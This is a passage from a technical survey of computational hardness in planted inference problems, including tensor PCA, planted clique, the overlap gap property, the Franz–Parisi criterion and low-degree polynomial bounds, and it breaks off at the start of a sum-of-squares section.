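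Tensor unfolding needs a λ of only about n^(3/4). At that signal strength, with β = 1, the exponent of the barrier is √n/54. For n = 10⁶ that is about 18.5, so the search would take roughly 10⁸ times longer than it would without a barrier.

This calculation contains no noise tensor, so its only local minima are those of the signal itself. Ben Arous and colleagues conclude that Langevin dynamics performs poorly because the signal is too weak at the equator, rather than because the landscape is complex.

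The conclusion is less convincing for gradient descent. The barrier shrinks as β grows, and gradient descent has no random kicks to push it back to the equator. Without the noise tensor, gradient descent would reach v from a random start in time about √n/(3s), so if it fails below the threshold, the noise tensor must be responsible. At a random point, the noise is about n/s times as steep as the signal, so gradient descent probably follows the noise into a local minimum.

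The failure below the threshold is also partly a conjecture. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that Langevin dynamics takes at least stretched exponential time, e^(n^c) for some positive c, when started from a point drawn from a certain high-temperature Boltzmann distribution. They only conjectured that it fails from a uniformly random start.

### Averaging along the walk

A search that starts with a larger overlap can avoid the barrier at the equator. In 2020, Biroli, Cammarota and Ricci-Tersenghi proposed averaging the gradient over many random configurations with the same overlap with the current estimate. The noise's contributions to the gradient largely cancel, while the signal's add up. They conjectured that this method works down to the same scale of signal strength as tensor unfolding, and supported this with simulations for p = 3 and a heuristic calculation based on the Kac–Rice formula.

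Das and Schramm (2026), in *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA*, proved that a single walk can do the averaging. Their method for hidden signs and odd p has two phases:

1. Run Glauber dynamics from a random start at a very high temperature and record the average value of each spin.
2. Replace each average by its sign, and run Glauber dynamics from there at a much lower, constant temperature.

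During the first phase, the configuration at any moment has essentially no overlap with x*, but each spin has a tiny bias that becomes detectable when averaged over a long time. For p = 3, the signs of these averages have an overlap of about s/√n with x*. The second phase needs a starting overlap of about 1/s, up to constants. The averages reach this overlap when s is about n^(1/4), so λ is about n^(3/4). For n = 10⁶, the overlap is then about 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random start.

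For even p, the averages are uninformative, so the method instead uses the leading eigenvector of the matrix of averaged products of pairs of spins. In the second part of the work, Das and Schramm prove the same result for Langevin dynamics on the sphere.

The proof requires about n^(3p) operations in the first phase, or n⁹ for p = 3, whereas spectral methods take about n³. Das and Schramm believe that a better analysis would close this gap. They also believe that annealing without averaging would fail, although proving that would settle the conjecture about uniformly random starts.

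Arguably, the landscape guides this method only in its second phase. In the first phase, the average of spin i is, to leading order, proportional to the average of xᵢ times the score over all sign vectors x. For p = 3, nearly every term cancels, leaving sums of tensor entries with a repeated index, such as Tᵢⱼⱼ. Earlier algorithms computed these sums, called partial traces, directly from the tensor, and the walk in the first phase is a slow way to compute them. If the tensor had no entries with repeated indices, the spin averages would vanish to leading order.

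### A route above the glassy states

If glassy states were the only obstacle, a search that stayed above them in energy should be fast. Zhou and Liao (2021), in *Circumventing spin glass traps by microcanonical spontaneous symmetry breaking*, tested this on planted 3-XORSAT written as a spin glass, with each spin in exactly K equations. Their walk flips spins at random and rejects any flip that would raise the energy above a fixed limit.

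For K = 10, glassy states appear when the energy per spin drops to −1.892. Below −1.313, configurations that overlap substantially with the planted solution exponentially outnumber the others. There are no glassy states between these two energies, so a walk held in this range will, given enough time, almost certainly end up near the planted solution.

The time the walk needs still grows exponentially with N because it has to cross an entropy barrier, a region of intermediate overlap with few configurations but no higher energy. With 1,008 spins and a limit of −1.50, individual runs of an improved version took between a million and a trillion flips. Ordinary Monte Carlo at a fixed temperature also avoided the glassy states and was slightly faster from the same start, with a 20% chance of success within 6.1 billion flips, compared with 7.1 billion at fixed energy.

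In this model, removing glassy states from the path does not make the search fast. Gaussian elimination easily solves the noiseless case that Zhou and Liao simulated, so their result describes how hard the problem is for algorithms that walk the landscape, not how hard it is in general.

They also looked for information about the planted solution in configurations sampled before the walk crossed the barrier. The average overlap appeared to be exactly zero, as expected when no equation repeats a variable, but the distribution of overlaps was slightly skewed. They suggested that a learning algorithm might use this skew to recover the planted solution, but left the question open.

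### Metropolis and the planted clique

In his original analysis of the planted clique, Jerrum studied a Metropolis process that moves between cliques. At each step, the process picks a random vertex. It adds the vertex if it is outside the current clique and adjacent to every member, and removes it with probability e^(−β) if it is already in the clique. Jerrum proved that when the planted clique has n^α vertices with α below 1/2, there are starting cliques from which the process takes more than polynomial time to reach a clique of even (1+ε) log₂ n vertices.

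Researchers often cite this theorem as the first evidence that finding cliques smaller than √n is hard. It supports that claim only if the process succeeds on larger cliques, which Jerrum had not shown. He wrote that failure above √n would be "a severe indictment" of the method.

Chen, Mossel and Zadik (2022), in *Almost-Linear Planted Cliques Elude the Metropolis Process*, studied planted cliques of size n^α. They proved that for every α below 1 and at every temperature, there are starting cliques from which the Metropolis process needs n^(Ω(log n)) steps, more than any polynomial, to collect a small constant multiple of log n planted vertices. Simulated tempering, which moves the temperature up and down during the run, does not help from these starting cliques. They also proved that the process fails from the empty clique, the natural starting point, when the inverse temperature β is either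 much smaller or much larger than log n. The process therefore fails even on cliques of size n^0.9, which can be found by counting neighbours, so its failure below √n is weak evidence that those smaller cliques are hard to find.

The proof counts cliques. In a graph with n = 10⁶ and a planted clique of 1,000 vertices, there are about 60 million 20-vertex cliques with no planted members for each one with exactly five. The process must pass through these mixed cliques to find the planted one. This bottleneck exists even at β = 0, where all cliques have equal weight, so the energy plays no role. The theorem is asymptotic, though, and the imbalance can be small in practice. If the planted clique has 31,623 vertices (n^0.75), there are fewer than two cliques with no planted members for each one with five.

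*Mismatching as a tool to enhance algorithmic performances of Monte Carlo methods* (2021) reports that a related Monte Carlo method, run at a temperature above the Bayes-optimal one, found cliques of order √n in simulations. Chen and colleagues' theorem also applies to this method, but only when it starts from unfavourable cliques, so the theorem does not rule out success from typical ones.

Gheissari, Jagannath and Xu (2023), in *Finding planted cliques using gradient descent*, instead let the search visit any set U of vertices and added a penalty for missing edges:

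H(U) = −(edges inside U) + γ × (missing edges inside U).

Each step of their gradient descent adds or removes the vertex that lowers H the most. Removing a vertex lowers H if it is adjacent to less than a fraction γ/(1+γ) of the other vertices in U (80% for γ = 4). In the full vertex set, every vertex is adjacent to only about half of the others, so a search that starts there begins by removing the vertices with the fewest neighbours, and clique members tend to survive. Gheissari and colleagues proved that, for any γ above 3, this search finds a planted clique of size C√n within n + 2k steps, with a probability as close to 1 as desired if C is large enough, but they did not calculate how large C must be.

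The same descent from the empty set fails for every α below 1. It soon stops at a set of order log n vertices, none of them planted. For γ above 9, the landscape has at least n^(c log n) such local minima, for some positive c. But they all have order log n vertices, and the only larger minimum is the planted clique, so a descent from the full vertex set does not encounter them. In simulations with 5,000 vertices and a planted clique of 70, runs from the full set ended at the planted clique, while those from the empty set ended at local minima with no planted vertices.

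## Can the geometry of the landscape prove that recovery is hard?

Simulated annealing, Langevin dynamics and the Metropolis process each needed a separate analysis, but mathematicians have also looked for features of a landscape that make many algorithms fail. The best known is the overlap gap property, which formalizes the idea that good solutions lie far apart with no other good solutions in between.

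### The gap and the argument from it

A problem has the overlap gap property if any two near-optimal solutions are either very similar or very different. According to *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021), Achlioptas and Ricci-Tersenghi discovered the property before it had a name, as did Mézard, Mora and Zecchina. In a planted problem, one usually compares each configuration with x*. There is a gap if, below some energy, some configurations have overlap at most m₁ with x* and others have at least m₂, but none fall in between.

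The main argument from the gap concerns problems without a planted solution. Take a spin glass with random couplings J, draw a second, independent set J′, and mix them:

J(t) = √(1−t) J + √t J′.

As t goes from 0 to 1, J turns gradually into J′, and every J(t) is a typical spin glass. Gamarnik and colleagues describe a theorem that rules out a range of overlaps when spins interact in groups of p, with p even and at least 4. Except with exponentially small probability, no near-optimal solution for one J(t) has an overlap in this range with a near-optimal solution for another.

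Now suppose that an algorithm finds a near-optimal solution for every t, and compare its output at t with its output at 0.

1. At t = 0 the two outputs are the same, so their overlap is 1.
2. At t = 1 the couplings are unrelated to the original ones, and the overlap is below the forbidden range.
3. If a small change in the couplings always changes the output only a little, the overlap cannot jump across the forbidden range. At some t it lies inside, which contradicts the theorem.

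The argument uses stability only in step 3. It does not apply to algorithms whose output can change completely after a tiny change in the input. Researchers have proved that approximate message passing, Langevin dynamics, low-degree polynomials and low-depth Boolean circuits are stable enough for this step, and a similar argument covers QAOA, a quantum optimisation method.

This argument does not carry over directly to planted problems. If we gradually redraw the noise but keep x* fixed, x* remains a good answer throughout, so a successful algorithm can keep returning it. Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, make the same contrast and expect planted solutions to be stable under noise. A gap around x* limits algorithms that move in small steps, because they have to pass through configurations inside the gap to reach x*. At low temperature,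 those configurations have exponentially less Boltzmann weight than the uninformative ones, so a Markov chain that starts in equilibrium among the uninformative ones takes exponentially long to cross the gap.

### Where the gap lies for planted cliques

In *The Landscape of the Planted Clique Problem*, Gamarnik and Zadik (2019) looked for a gap around the planted clique. The posterior does not help, because a planted clique with more than 2 log₂ n vertices is the only set of its size with nonzero probability. They therefore scored each set of K vertices by the number of edges inside it, and let K be larger than the clique size k.

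Let z be the number of clique members in a set of K vertices. Ignoring logarithms, the densest such sets in a random graph have about K²/4 edges plus a bonus of order K^(3/2), because there are so many sets to choose from. Including z clique members adds about z²/4 edges, since the members are all joined to each other, but it also leaves fewer sets to choose from, which reduces the bonus by about z√K. The loss is larger than the gain until z reaches about √K. The maximum edge count therefore falls and then rises as z increases, and this dip produces an overlap gap.

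A random set of K vertices already contains about kK/n clique members. If this is more than √K, the search starts on the far side of the dip, where adding clique members increases the number of edges. That requires

K > n²/k².

With the natural choice K = k, the condition becomes k > n^(2/3). But K can be as large as n, so some choice of K avoids the gap whenever k is well above √n. For k below √n, no choice of K helps the search. Making K larger than k² removes the dip, and therefore the gap, but only because z can never reach √K. The edge count then falls over the whole range of z, so the densest sets contain almost no clique members.

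In a graph with ten million vertices, a clique of 4,000 is slightly larger than √n, which is about 3,162. A random set of 4,000 vertices contains one or two clique members, well below the dip near 63. A random set of K = 6.25 million vertices contains about 2,500 clique members, which equals √K, so the gap closes at around this size.

Most of this picture is a conjecture. Gamarnik and Zadik proved that a formula with these features is an upper bound on the number of edges, and they conjecture that the true maximum behaves the same way. They proved the gap only for K up to about n^0.0917. *Densest Subgraphs of a Dense Erdős-Rényi Graph. Asymptotics, Landscape and Universality* (2022) proves more theorems about the gap in this model.

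If the conjecture is correct, a low-temperature chain that swaps one vertex at a time between k-vertex sets can take exponential time for every k up to n^(2/3). Counting neighbours finds cliques much smaller than n^(2/3), so the gap at K = k is a property of one way of searching. The threshold is √n only when K is chosen optimally. This makes √n more convincing as a limit, but K is just one of many parts of the search that a programmer could change.

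### Sparse regression

Gamarnik and Zadik had earlier studied a planted vector of n zeros and ones, with exactly k ones, that the solver must recover from m noisy random linear measurements. The energy is the squared error between the measurements and those the candidate predicts. In *High-Dimensional Regression with Binary Coefficients. Estimating Squared Error and the Phase Transition* (2017), they calculated the smallest squared error at each overlap with the planted vector. The vector with the best fit changes from almost entirely wrong to almost entirely right near

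m = 2k ln n / ln(2k/σ² + 1),

where σ² is the noise variance. For n = 10⁶, k = 100 and σ² = 1, this is about 520 measurements. The LASSO, a standard polynomial-time method, needs about 2k ln n, or 2,760. An overlap gap exists when m is below c k ln n for a sufficiently small constant c, so the proof covers the lower part of the hard range and leaves the rest open.

### The Franz–Parisi potential

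An overlap gap describes only the lowest energies. Silvio Franz and Giorgio Parisi introduced a potential in the 1990s that also takes into account how many configurations there are. They fix a reference configuration, drawn from the Boltzmann distribution, and compute the free energy of all configurations at a given overlap with it. In the Bayes-optimal setting, x* can serve as the reference, since it is distributed like a posterior draw. The potential at overlap m is then, up to a constant,

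V(m) = −(1/N) × average of ln(posterior probability of overlap m with x*).

A maximum of V between small and large overlaps is a free-energy barrier that a local search must cross. V is extremely difficult to compute exactly in most models. The function φ(m), which describes AMP, is one approximation to V.

Bandeira, El Alaoui and colleagues (2022), in *The Franz-Parisi Criterion and Computational Trade-offs in High Dimensional Statistics*, used a cruder approximation that takes the average before the logarithm. It led them to a test for whether detection is hard. They considered Gaussian additive models, where the data are Y = λu + Z for a hidden vector u and Gaussian noise Z. Spiked matrices and tensors have this form. Draw two signals u and u′ independently from the prior and compute

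FP(D) = E[ e^(λ²⟨u,u′⟩), counting only pairs with |⟨u,u′⟩| ≤ δ ],

where δ is the overlap that two draws exceed with probability about e^(−D). The Franz–Parisi criterion classifies the problem as hard at level D if FP(D) stays bounded as n grows.

Without the cutoff δ, a bounded average would mean that no method at all can reliably detect the signal. The cutoff removes pairs so similar that a solver would need about e^D random guesses to find one. If the average diverges only because of those pairs, the data contain a detectable signal, but getting close enough to use it should take about e^D time.

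The spiked tensor shows how this works. Two random unit vectors have overlap m with probability of about e^(−nm²/2), and the corresponding tensors have overlap m^p. The cutoff is therefore at m = √(2D/n). There, the factor e^(λ²m^p) outweighs the small probability e^(−D) if λ²(2D/n)^(p/2) is larger than D, which up to constants means

λ > n^(p/4) D^(−(p−2)/4).

This is the same trade-off as in the Kikuchi hierarchy, with D in place of the group size ℓ. For p = 3 and small D, the threshold is about n^(3/4), the same as for tensor unfolding.

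The barrier at the equator in the previous section gave a threshold of order n for the same problem. Bandeira and colleagues attribute the difference to temperature. The earlier calculation kept the inverse temperature β fixed, while the posterior has β = λ/√n. At that value, the barrier's exponent n/(54β²s²) becomes n³/(54λ⁴), which is of order 1 once λ reaches n^(3/4). The calculation omits the noise tensor, so it does not show that Langevin dynamics succeeds at this temperature. Bandeira and colleagues leave open whether any Markov chain reaches the threshold.

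### Equivalence with low-degree polynomials

For Gaussian additive models, Bandeira and colleagues proved that the criterion agrees with low-degree hardness, up to logarithmic factors in D and an arbitrarily small relative change in λ. Low-degree hardness means that no polynomial of degree at most D in the data clearly separates planted from null data. The low-degree calculation takes the same average as FP(D), but it keeps the pairs with high overlap and truncates the exponential's Taylor series at degree D. The truncated series nearly equals the exponential at small overlaps and grows too slowly at large overlaps for the rare pairs there to dominate the average.

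A bound on polynomials then implies a barrier in the landscape. This holds when the signal prior is uniform over a finite, sufficiently symmetric set and the signal strength is within a constant factor of the low-degree bound. Local Markov chains at the posterior's temperature then need time exponential in D from some starting points. As with Jerrum's theorem, these starting points may be unfavourable.

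For planted sparse models, which include planted clique and sparse regression, Bandeira and colleagues proved that hardness by the criterion implies low-degree hardness, but not the converse. They used this result to find the sharp low-degree threshold for detection in sparse regression, after excluding some rare data sets that would distort the average. When k is n^(1/9) and the noise is low, detection is low-degree hard below about k ln(n/k) measurements, and a simple polynomial-time test succeeds above that. Known fast methods for recovery need about twice as many measurements. Between the two values, a bound on detection gives no evidence that recovery is hard.

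The equivalence fails for some simple problems with binary data. For example, let the null model be n fair coin flips and the planted model be a random string with exactly 95% heads. Counting heads distinguishes the two. But two different planted strings can never produce the same data, so every pair with u ≠ u′ contributes zero to the average, and the criterion classifies this trivial problem as hard. It still fails when noise is added. It also fails for a graph with one unusually dense and one unusually sparse group of vertices, even though the largest eigenvalue of a suitable matrix reveals the dense group.

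Bandeira and colleagues also show how to create an overlap gap artificially. The teacher prepares a list of sets of k vertices and plants the clique on one of them, rather than on any k vertices. The teacher can choose the list so that no two sets on it have an intermediate overlap, and its length can still be exponential in a power of n. The gap then exists whether k is above or below √n. A criterion that treats every overlap gap as a sign of hardness will therefore misclassify some easy problems as hard.

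In the graph with dense and sparse groups, the criterion works again if the overlap counts shared vertices without distinguishing the two groups. *An Optimized Franz-Parisi Criterion and its Equivalence with SQ Lower Bounds* (Chen, Misiakiewicz and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice of overlap part of the criterion. Its version discards the rare set of signal pairs whose removal makes the average smallest, subject to a symmetry condition. The paper proves that this version is essentially equivalent to lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the samples. The proof needs a condition on how pairs of signals correlate, which holds for Gaussian additive models, planted sparse models and several others.

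For Gaussian additive models, the best pairs to discard are those with the largest overlap, so the original criterion was already the right one. In other models, the discarded pairs need not be close in any space that an algorithm moves through. The optimised criterion covers more problems but is less closely connected to barriers in a landscape.

### An easy problem with an overlap gap

Li and Schramm found an overlap gap in the problem of finding the shortest path between two vertices of a graph, a standard topic in introductory algorithms courses. They took a random graph on n vertices where each pair is joined with probability C ln n/n, for a constant C above 1. Two nearly shortest paths in this graph are either identical or share only a small fraction of their edges. If they shared half their edges, they would form a short cycle near one of the endpoints, and short cycles are rare.

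The gap argument correctly shows here that no sufficiently stable algorithm reliably finds a nearly shortest path. Yet breadth-first search, which explores the graph outwards from one endpoint, finds the shortest path in time proportional to the size of the graph. The search is unstable because removing one edge can make the shortest path completely different. Before this example, the only easy problem known to have a gap was solving random XOR equations. Researchers had mostly treated it as a special case because Gaussian elimination, which solves it, relies on exact algebra.

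Requiring stability also restricts algorithms less than it appears to. Li and Schramm proved that polynomials of any fixed degree fail with at least some constant probability, but a polynomial of degree about ln n/ln ln n solves the problem with probability tending to 1. For each edge, it sums over all paths of the right length that use that edge. The gap had excluded only algorithms that almost never fail, and most users don't need that much reliability.

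Brice Huang and Mark Sellke narrowed this loophole two months later. They showed that if the gap is absent with probability f(n), polynomials of degree well below ln(1/f(n)) cannot have even a constant chance of success. This gives a much stronger bound than before for finding large cliques in an ordinary random graph. In the shortest-path problem, the gap is absent too often for the bound to rule out the successful polynomial.

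Koehler and Shin (2025), in *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem*, showed that the overlap gap depends on how the problem is formulated. They replaced the single path with a tree that connects the starting vertex to every other vertex and minimises the sum of the distances. Either problem is easy to convert into the other, but the path version has an overlap gap and a free-energy barrier, while the tree version has neither. As the graph changes gradually, the overlap between the old and new trees decreases smoothly from 1 to 0. The path to one particular vertex can still change completely, because it is only a tiny part of the tree.

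### How much of the inference survives

The usual reply to the shortest-path example is that the gap was only ever proven to rule out stable algorithms. The example doesn't contradict that theorem, but researchers had also used the gap as evidence about all fast algorithms, and that use requires some further reason to think that instability does not help. Li and Schramm list features that might set shortest path apart, such as having only polynomially many near-optimal solutions, but nobody has shown which of these, if any, explains why the problem is easy despite the gap.

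Shortest path has no planted solution, so it is not a direct counterexample for recovery. The clique calculation gives a similar reason for caution about recovery, since the gap at K = k persists up to n^(2/3) but disappears when the search uses larger sets. In both problems, enlarging the objects being searched removed the gap. To argue from a gap that recovery is hard, one would have to show that no such change helps. The clique result below √n covers only one family of changes and is mostly conjectural.

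The Franz–Parisi criterion has a better record on tensors than the older barrier calculations. But for Gaussian additive models it is almost equivalent to the low-degree bound, so the two are not independent evidence. Mao's counterexample to the low-degree conjecture therefore weakens both as evidence about polynomial-time algorithms in general. Accordingly, Choi, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems*, treat the low-degree bounds they compute from overlaps as conjectural evidence.

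To assess any such evidence, Li and Schramm suggest checking whether the excluded algorithms work where the problem is easy. Local chains on k-vertex sets probably fail for planted cliques of size between √n and n^(2/3), where recovery is easy, so their failure below √n is only weak evidence of hardness. Low-degree polynomials pass this check in most of the planted problems that researchers have studied.

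## What evidence of hardness does not depend on the landscape?

The limits of low-degree polynomials are evidence of hardness that does not rely on a landscape, because evaluating a polynomial does not involve moving from one candidate to the next, but they do not prove hardness. Other evidence of this kind, which also falls short of proof, comes from convex relaxations, algorithms that use only averages of the data, and reductions that turn one planted problem into another.

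### Why nobody has a proof

If P = NP, a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A polynomial-time algorithm could then find the largest clique in any graph, which is the planted one when its size k exceeds 2 log₂ n by a constant factor. A proof that planted clique has no polynomial-time algorithm would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. Whether P ≠ NP is still an open question, and Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, December 2026) that there are no good approaches to it.

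A proof of P ≠ NP would not show that recovering a planted solution is hard, because P ≠ NP concerns only worst-case hardness. Wein notes that no current technique derives the hardness of such recovery problems from P ≠ NP.

Complexity theorists also use stronger assumptions. The exponential time hypothesis held that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. It implied that finding a k-clique in the worst case takes time n^(ck) for some constant c, roughly as long as trying every set of k vertices. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that such consequences may still be true but have lost this support. The planted clique conjecture was never based on the hypothesis, because a lower bound for worst-case graphs does not imply one for random graphs.

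The planted clique conjecture has several versions. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) uses a version in which, for some constants α between 0 and 1 and δ between 0 and 1/2, any algorithm of size n^(O((log n)^α)) accepts a null graph and a graph with a planted clique of n^δ vertices with probabilities that differ by at most 1/3. This limit is above polynomial but below the n^(O(log n)) of exhaustive search, and this version needs to hold for only one value of δ. The version that Kunisky and Mao describe as widely believed covers every clique size up to n^(1/2−ε), but only polynomial-time algorithms.

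### The low-degree advantage

Let f be a polynomial in the data, such as the number of triangles in a graph, which has degree 3. A useful f is large on planted data and small on null data. The low-degree advantage measures the best that any polynomial of degree at most D can do:

Adv_D = max over f of E_planted[f(Y)] / √(E_null[f(Y)²]).

A constant f gives 1, so the advantage is at least 1. If the advantage stays bounded as n grows, no polynomial of degree D strongly separates the two models, meaning that the difference between a polynomial's averages under the two models is never much larger than the polynomial's random fluctuations.

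The advantage is often easy to calculate. Let L(Y) be the likelihood ratio, the probability of Y in the planted model divided by its probability in the null model. Then E_planted[f] = E_null[L f]. With no limit on the degree, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that L itself is the best choice of f. With the limit, the best choice is the part of L that polynomials of degree D can express. This gives

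Adv_D² = Σᵢ (E_planted[hᵢ(Y)])²,

where the hᵢ are polynomials that span everything of degree at most D and are orthonormal in the null model (each has mean square 1, and the product of any two averages zero).

For planted clique, the hᵢ are products of the ±1 edge variables Xᵢⱼ, the same products that the pattern-counting algorithms of Kunisky and Mao add up. Their squared averages combine in the same way as the signal-to-noise ratio of those algorithms, so all the products on v vertices together contribute about

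(k²/n)^v / v! × (number of patterns with at most D edges on v labelled vertices).

If k = n^(1/2−ε), the first factor is n^(−2εv). There are at most 2^(v²/2) patterns on v vertices, too few to offset this factor until v reaches about 4ε log₂ n. Patterns large and dense enough to matter have on the order of log² n edges. Wein states the resulting theorem, which is that for k = n^a with a below 1/2, no polynomial of degree up to nearly log² n separates the two models, even weakly.

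When a is above 1/2, a polynomial of degree 1, the total number of edges, is enough. A clique of √n vertices raises this number by 0.7 standard deviations, and one of 10√n vertices raises it by about 71.

The degree bound is close to the best possible. A clique of 2 log₂ n vertices has about 2(log₂ n)² edges, so an exhaustive search for such cliques should correspond to a polynomial of roughly that degree.

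### The advantage for a spiked tensor

In the spiked tensor T = λ v^(⊗p) + W, the null data are independent standard Gaussians, and the orthonormal polynomials are products of Hermite polynomials. Before scaling, the first two Hermite polynomials are y and y² − 1. If the mean of y shifts from 0 to μ, their averages become μ and μ², and the average of the k-th becomes μ^k. The planted average of a product of Hermite polynomials is therefore a moment of the signal.

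The formula for Adv_D² squares these averages. The square of an average over v is an average over two independent copies, v and v′. Let m = ⟨v, v′⟩ be their overlap. Adding up all the products of total degree d gives (λ^(2d)/d!) E[m^(pd)], so

Adv_D² = Σ_{d=0}^{D} (λ^(2d)/d!) E[m^(pd)].

This is the Taylor series of E[e^(λ²m^p)], the average behind the Franz–Parisi criterion, stopped at degree D.

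Suppose that the entries of v are ±1/√n with random signs. Then m is an average of n random signs, which is close to a Gaussian with variance 1/n. Its moment E[m^(pd)] is at most about (pd/(en))^(pd/2), and d! is about (d/e)^d. The degree-d term is therefore about

[ c λ² n^(−p/2) d^(p/2−1) ]^d, with c = e(p/e)^(p/2).

If the bracket is below 1/2 for every d up to D, the sum stays bounded. For p of 3 or more, the bracket is largest at d = D, which gives the condition

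λ well below n^(p/4) D^(−(p−2)/4).

Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira (2019) proved this bound in *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing*. They also proved that the advantage diverges if λ is a sufficiently large multiple of the same expression and D grows with n. The trade-off is the same as for the Kikuchi algorithms, with D in place of the group size ℓ.

For example, when p = 4 and λ = n/10, the terms fall from 0.03 at d = 1 to about 0.0004 at d = 7, then rise and pass 1 at d = 19. Polynomials of degree 15 or less have almost no advantage, while those of much higher degree have a large one. For large n, the turning point does not depend on n. This fits the earlier finding that polynomial-time algorithms exist for every λ = cn, with a running time that grows as c shrinks.

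For a matrix, p = 2 and the power of d disappears. If the entries of x* have mean square 1, the ratio of successive terms approaches 1/Δ, so the sum converges when the noise level Δ is above 1 and diverges when it is below 1. Kunisky and colleagues proved that above Δ = 1 the advantage stays bounded up to a degree just below n/log n, even if only a small fixed fraction ρ of the entries are nonzero. When ρ is small enough, exhaustive search succeeds at some of these noise levels, and the calculation predicts that detection there takes nearly exponential time. AMP also stops beating a random guess at Δ = 1, although its analysis covers only that algorithm and does not bound polynomials.

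### From polynomials to all fast algorithms

A polynomial of fixed degree has a polynomial number of terms, so a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time if its coefficients are easy to find. The prediction of hardness assumes the converse, that some polynomial of degree about log n can achieve whatever a polynomial-time algorithm can.

The main reason to believe this is that such polynomials can imitate many known algorithms. Polynomials of degree about log n can find a leading eigenvector if its eigenvalue is clearly separated from the rest, and counts of small subgraphs are themselves polynomials. But computers can also quickly evaluate some polynomials of very high degree, such as the determinant of a matrix. The method relies on the assumption that these do not help with natural statistical problems.

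Samuel Hopkins made the assumption precise in a 2018 thesis. Mao's version of the low-degree conjecture for graphs requires a null model where every edge is a fair coin flip and a planted model that does not change when the vertices are relabeled. Suppose the advantage stays bounded up to degree (log n)^(1+c) for some c > 0. The conjecture is that once any fixed fraction of the planted graph's edges is replaced with fresh coin flips, no polynomial-time test can reliably tell the result from a null graph.

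The coin flips exclude methods such as Gaussian elimination, which can fail after a few errors. The symmetry excludes planted data drawn from an error-correcting code, which an efficient decoder could detect even after some errors. Mao's disproof of the conjecture, explained in the next section, shows that these conditions are not sufficient. A broader version of the conjecture equates degree D with a running time of about n^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

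Without the general conjecture, the case for the method rests on how well it has worked on particular problems. Sparse PCA is a demanding test because the method must predict a running time as well as a threshold. In one version, the algorithm receives a number of samples proportional to n, each drawn from a Gaussian vector with n entries. The samples vary slightly more along a hidden direction with k nonzero entries. When the signal is too weak for the leading eigenvalue to reveal it, the best known algorithms take time of about e^(k²/n), ignoring logarithms. According to Wein, polynomials of degree well below k²/n fail in this case, and k²/n is the degree that the broader version of the conjecture predicts.

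### What a small advantage rigorously implies

Without any conjecture, a small advantage implies little. Even if every polynomial of degree D has the same average in both models, a polynomial could still be distributed differently in the two, and a test could use that difference. For instance, a polynomial could always be near zero on null data but take large positive and negative values on planted data. One important open problem Wein lists is to rule out tests that compare a polynomial with a cutoff.

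Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, proved the first results of this kind for planted data with added noise. Their strongest theorem is about n-bit strings whose planted distribution is unchanged by any reordering of the bits. If the advantage, measured without the constant polynomial, tends to zero up to degree of order log n, no test of any kind can reliably tell the noisy planted strings from random ones. Because of this symmetry, only the number of ones matters, so the problem is one-dimensional.

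One theorem for Gaussian matrices concerns counts of a small connected pattern, with each copy weighted by the product of its matrix entries. For any pattern of fixed size, the count has nearly the same distribution with and without the planted signal. The theorem applies, for example, to a matrix λuuᵀ plus Gaussian noise, where u is a unit vector with n^0.4 nonzero entries and λ = n^0.3. An exhaustive search can detect this signal because it needs λ of only about n^0.2, but known fast algorithms need about n^0.4. The theorem implies that counting any fixed pattern also fails to detect it.

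Excluding spectral methods in the same way would require patterns with about log n vertices, which are too large for the proof to handle. The theorems also do not apply to planted clique, because relabelling the vertices of a graph does not produce every reordering of its edges, and the matrix theorem assumes Gaussian entries. For planted clique, Wein's theorem therefore excludes strong and weak separation by polynomials, but not every test that uses polynomials.

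### When detection is easier than recovery

An advantage bound concerns detection. If detection is hard, recovery is usually hard too, because an algorithm that finds the planted clique can check that it is there. But detection can be much easier than recovery, and then the advantage is large even where recovery seems hard.

The planted submatrix problem, for example, starts with a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise and adds λ to every entry where a random set of rows crosses the matching columns. Take n = 10⁶, a set of about 31,600 rows and λ = 0.008. The sum of all the entries above the diagonal is about 5.6 standard deviations higher than in pure noise, so detection is easy. But the sum of a single row in the set rises by only a quarter of a standard deviation, and the leading eigenvector would reveal the set only if the signal were about four times as strong.

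In 2022, Tselil Schramm and Alexander Wein developed a method for recovery that replaces the advantage with the smallest mean squared error that a polynomial of degree at most D can achieve. For planted clique, the quantity to estimate is 1 if vertex 1 belongs to the clique and 0 otherwise. Always guessing k/n gives an error of about k/n. For k = n^a with a below 1/2, polynomials of degree up to nearly log² n do no better than this, to leading order. For a above 1/2, polynomials of fixed degree can have an error below any chosen power of 1/n. An error well below 1/n is enough to identify the whole clique.

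Proofs of this kind tend to need intricate combinatorics for each new model. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (Li, 2026) returns to the advantage but needs only a much weaker bound on it. A random guess at the planted submatrix is good with only exponentially small probability. A successful recovery algorithm would therefore give a test with very unequal error rates, one that almost never reports a signal in pure noise. Such a test would require an enormous advantage, so a mild upper bound rules it out.

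For a submatrix on n^(1−b) rows with λ = n^(−a) and b below 1/2, this argument predicts that even partial recovery takes time about exp(n^(2a)) whenever a + b exceeds 1/2. The best known algorithms take about this long where recovery is possible. The example above has a = 0.35 and b = 0.25, so it is in the hard range. This conclusion assumes that the low-degree prediction is correct for a related detection problem, whereas Schramm and Wein's bounds on polynomials need no such assumption.

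### Sum-of-squares

A sum-of-squares algorithm searches for a proof that a graph has no clique of k vertices. If the graph contained such cliques, we could pick one at random and let xᵢ be 1 if vertex i belongs to it and 0 otherwise. We could then compute the average of any product of these variables. For example, the average of x₁x₂x₃ would be the probability that vertices 1, 2 and 3 all belong to the clique.

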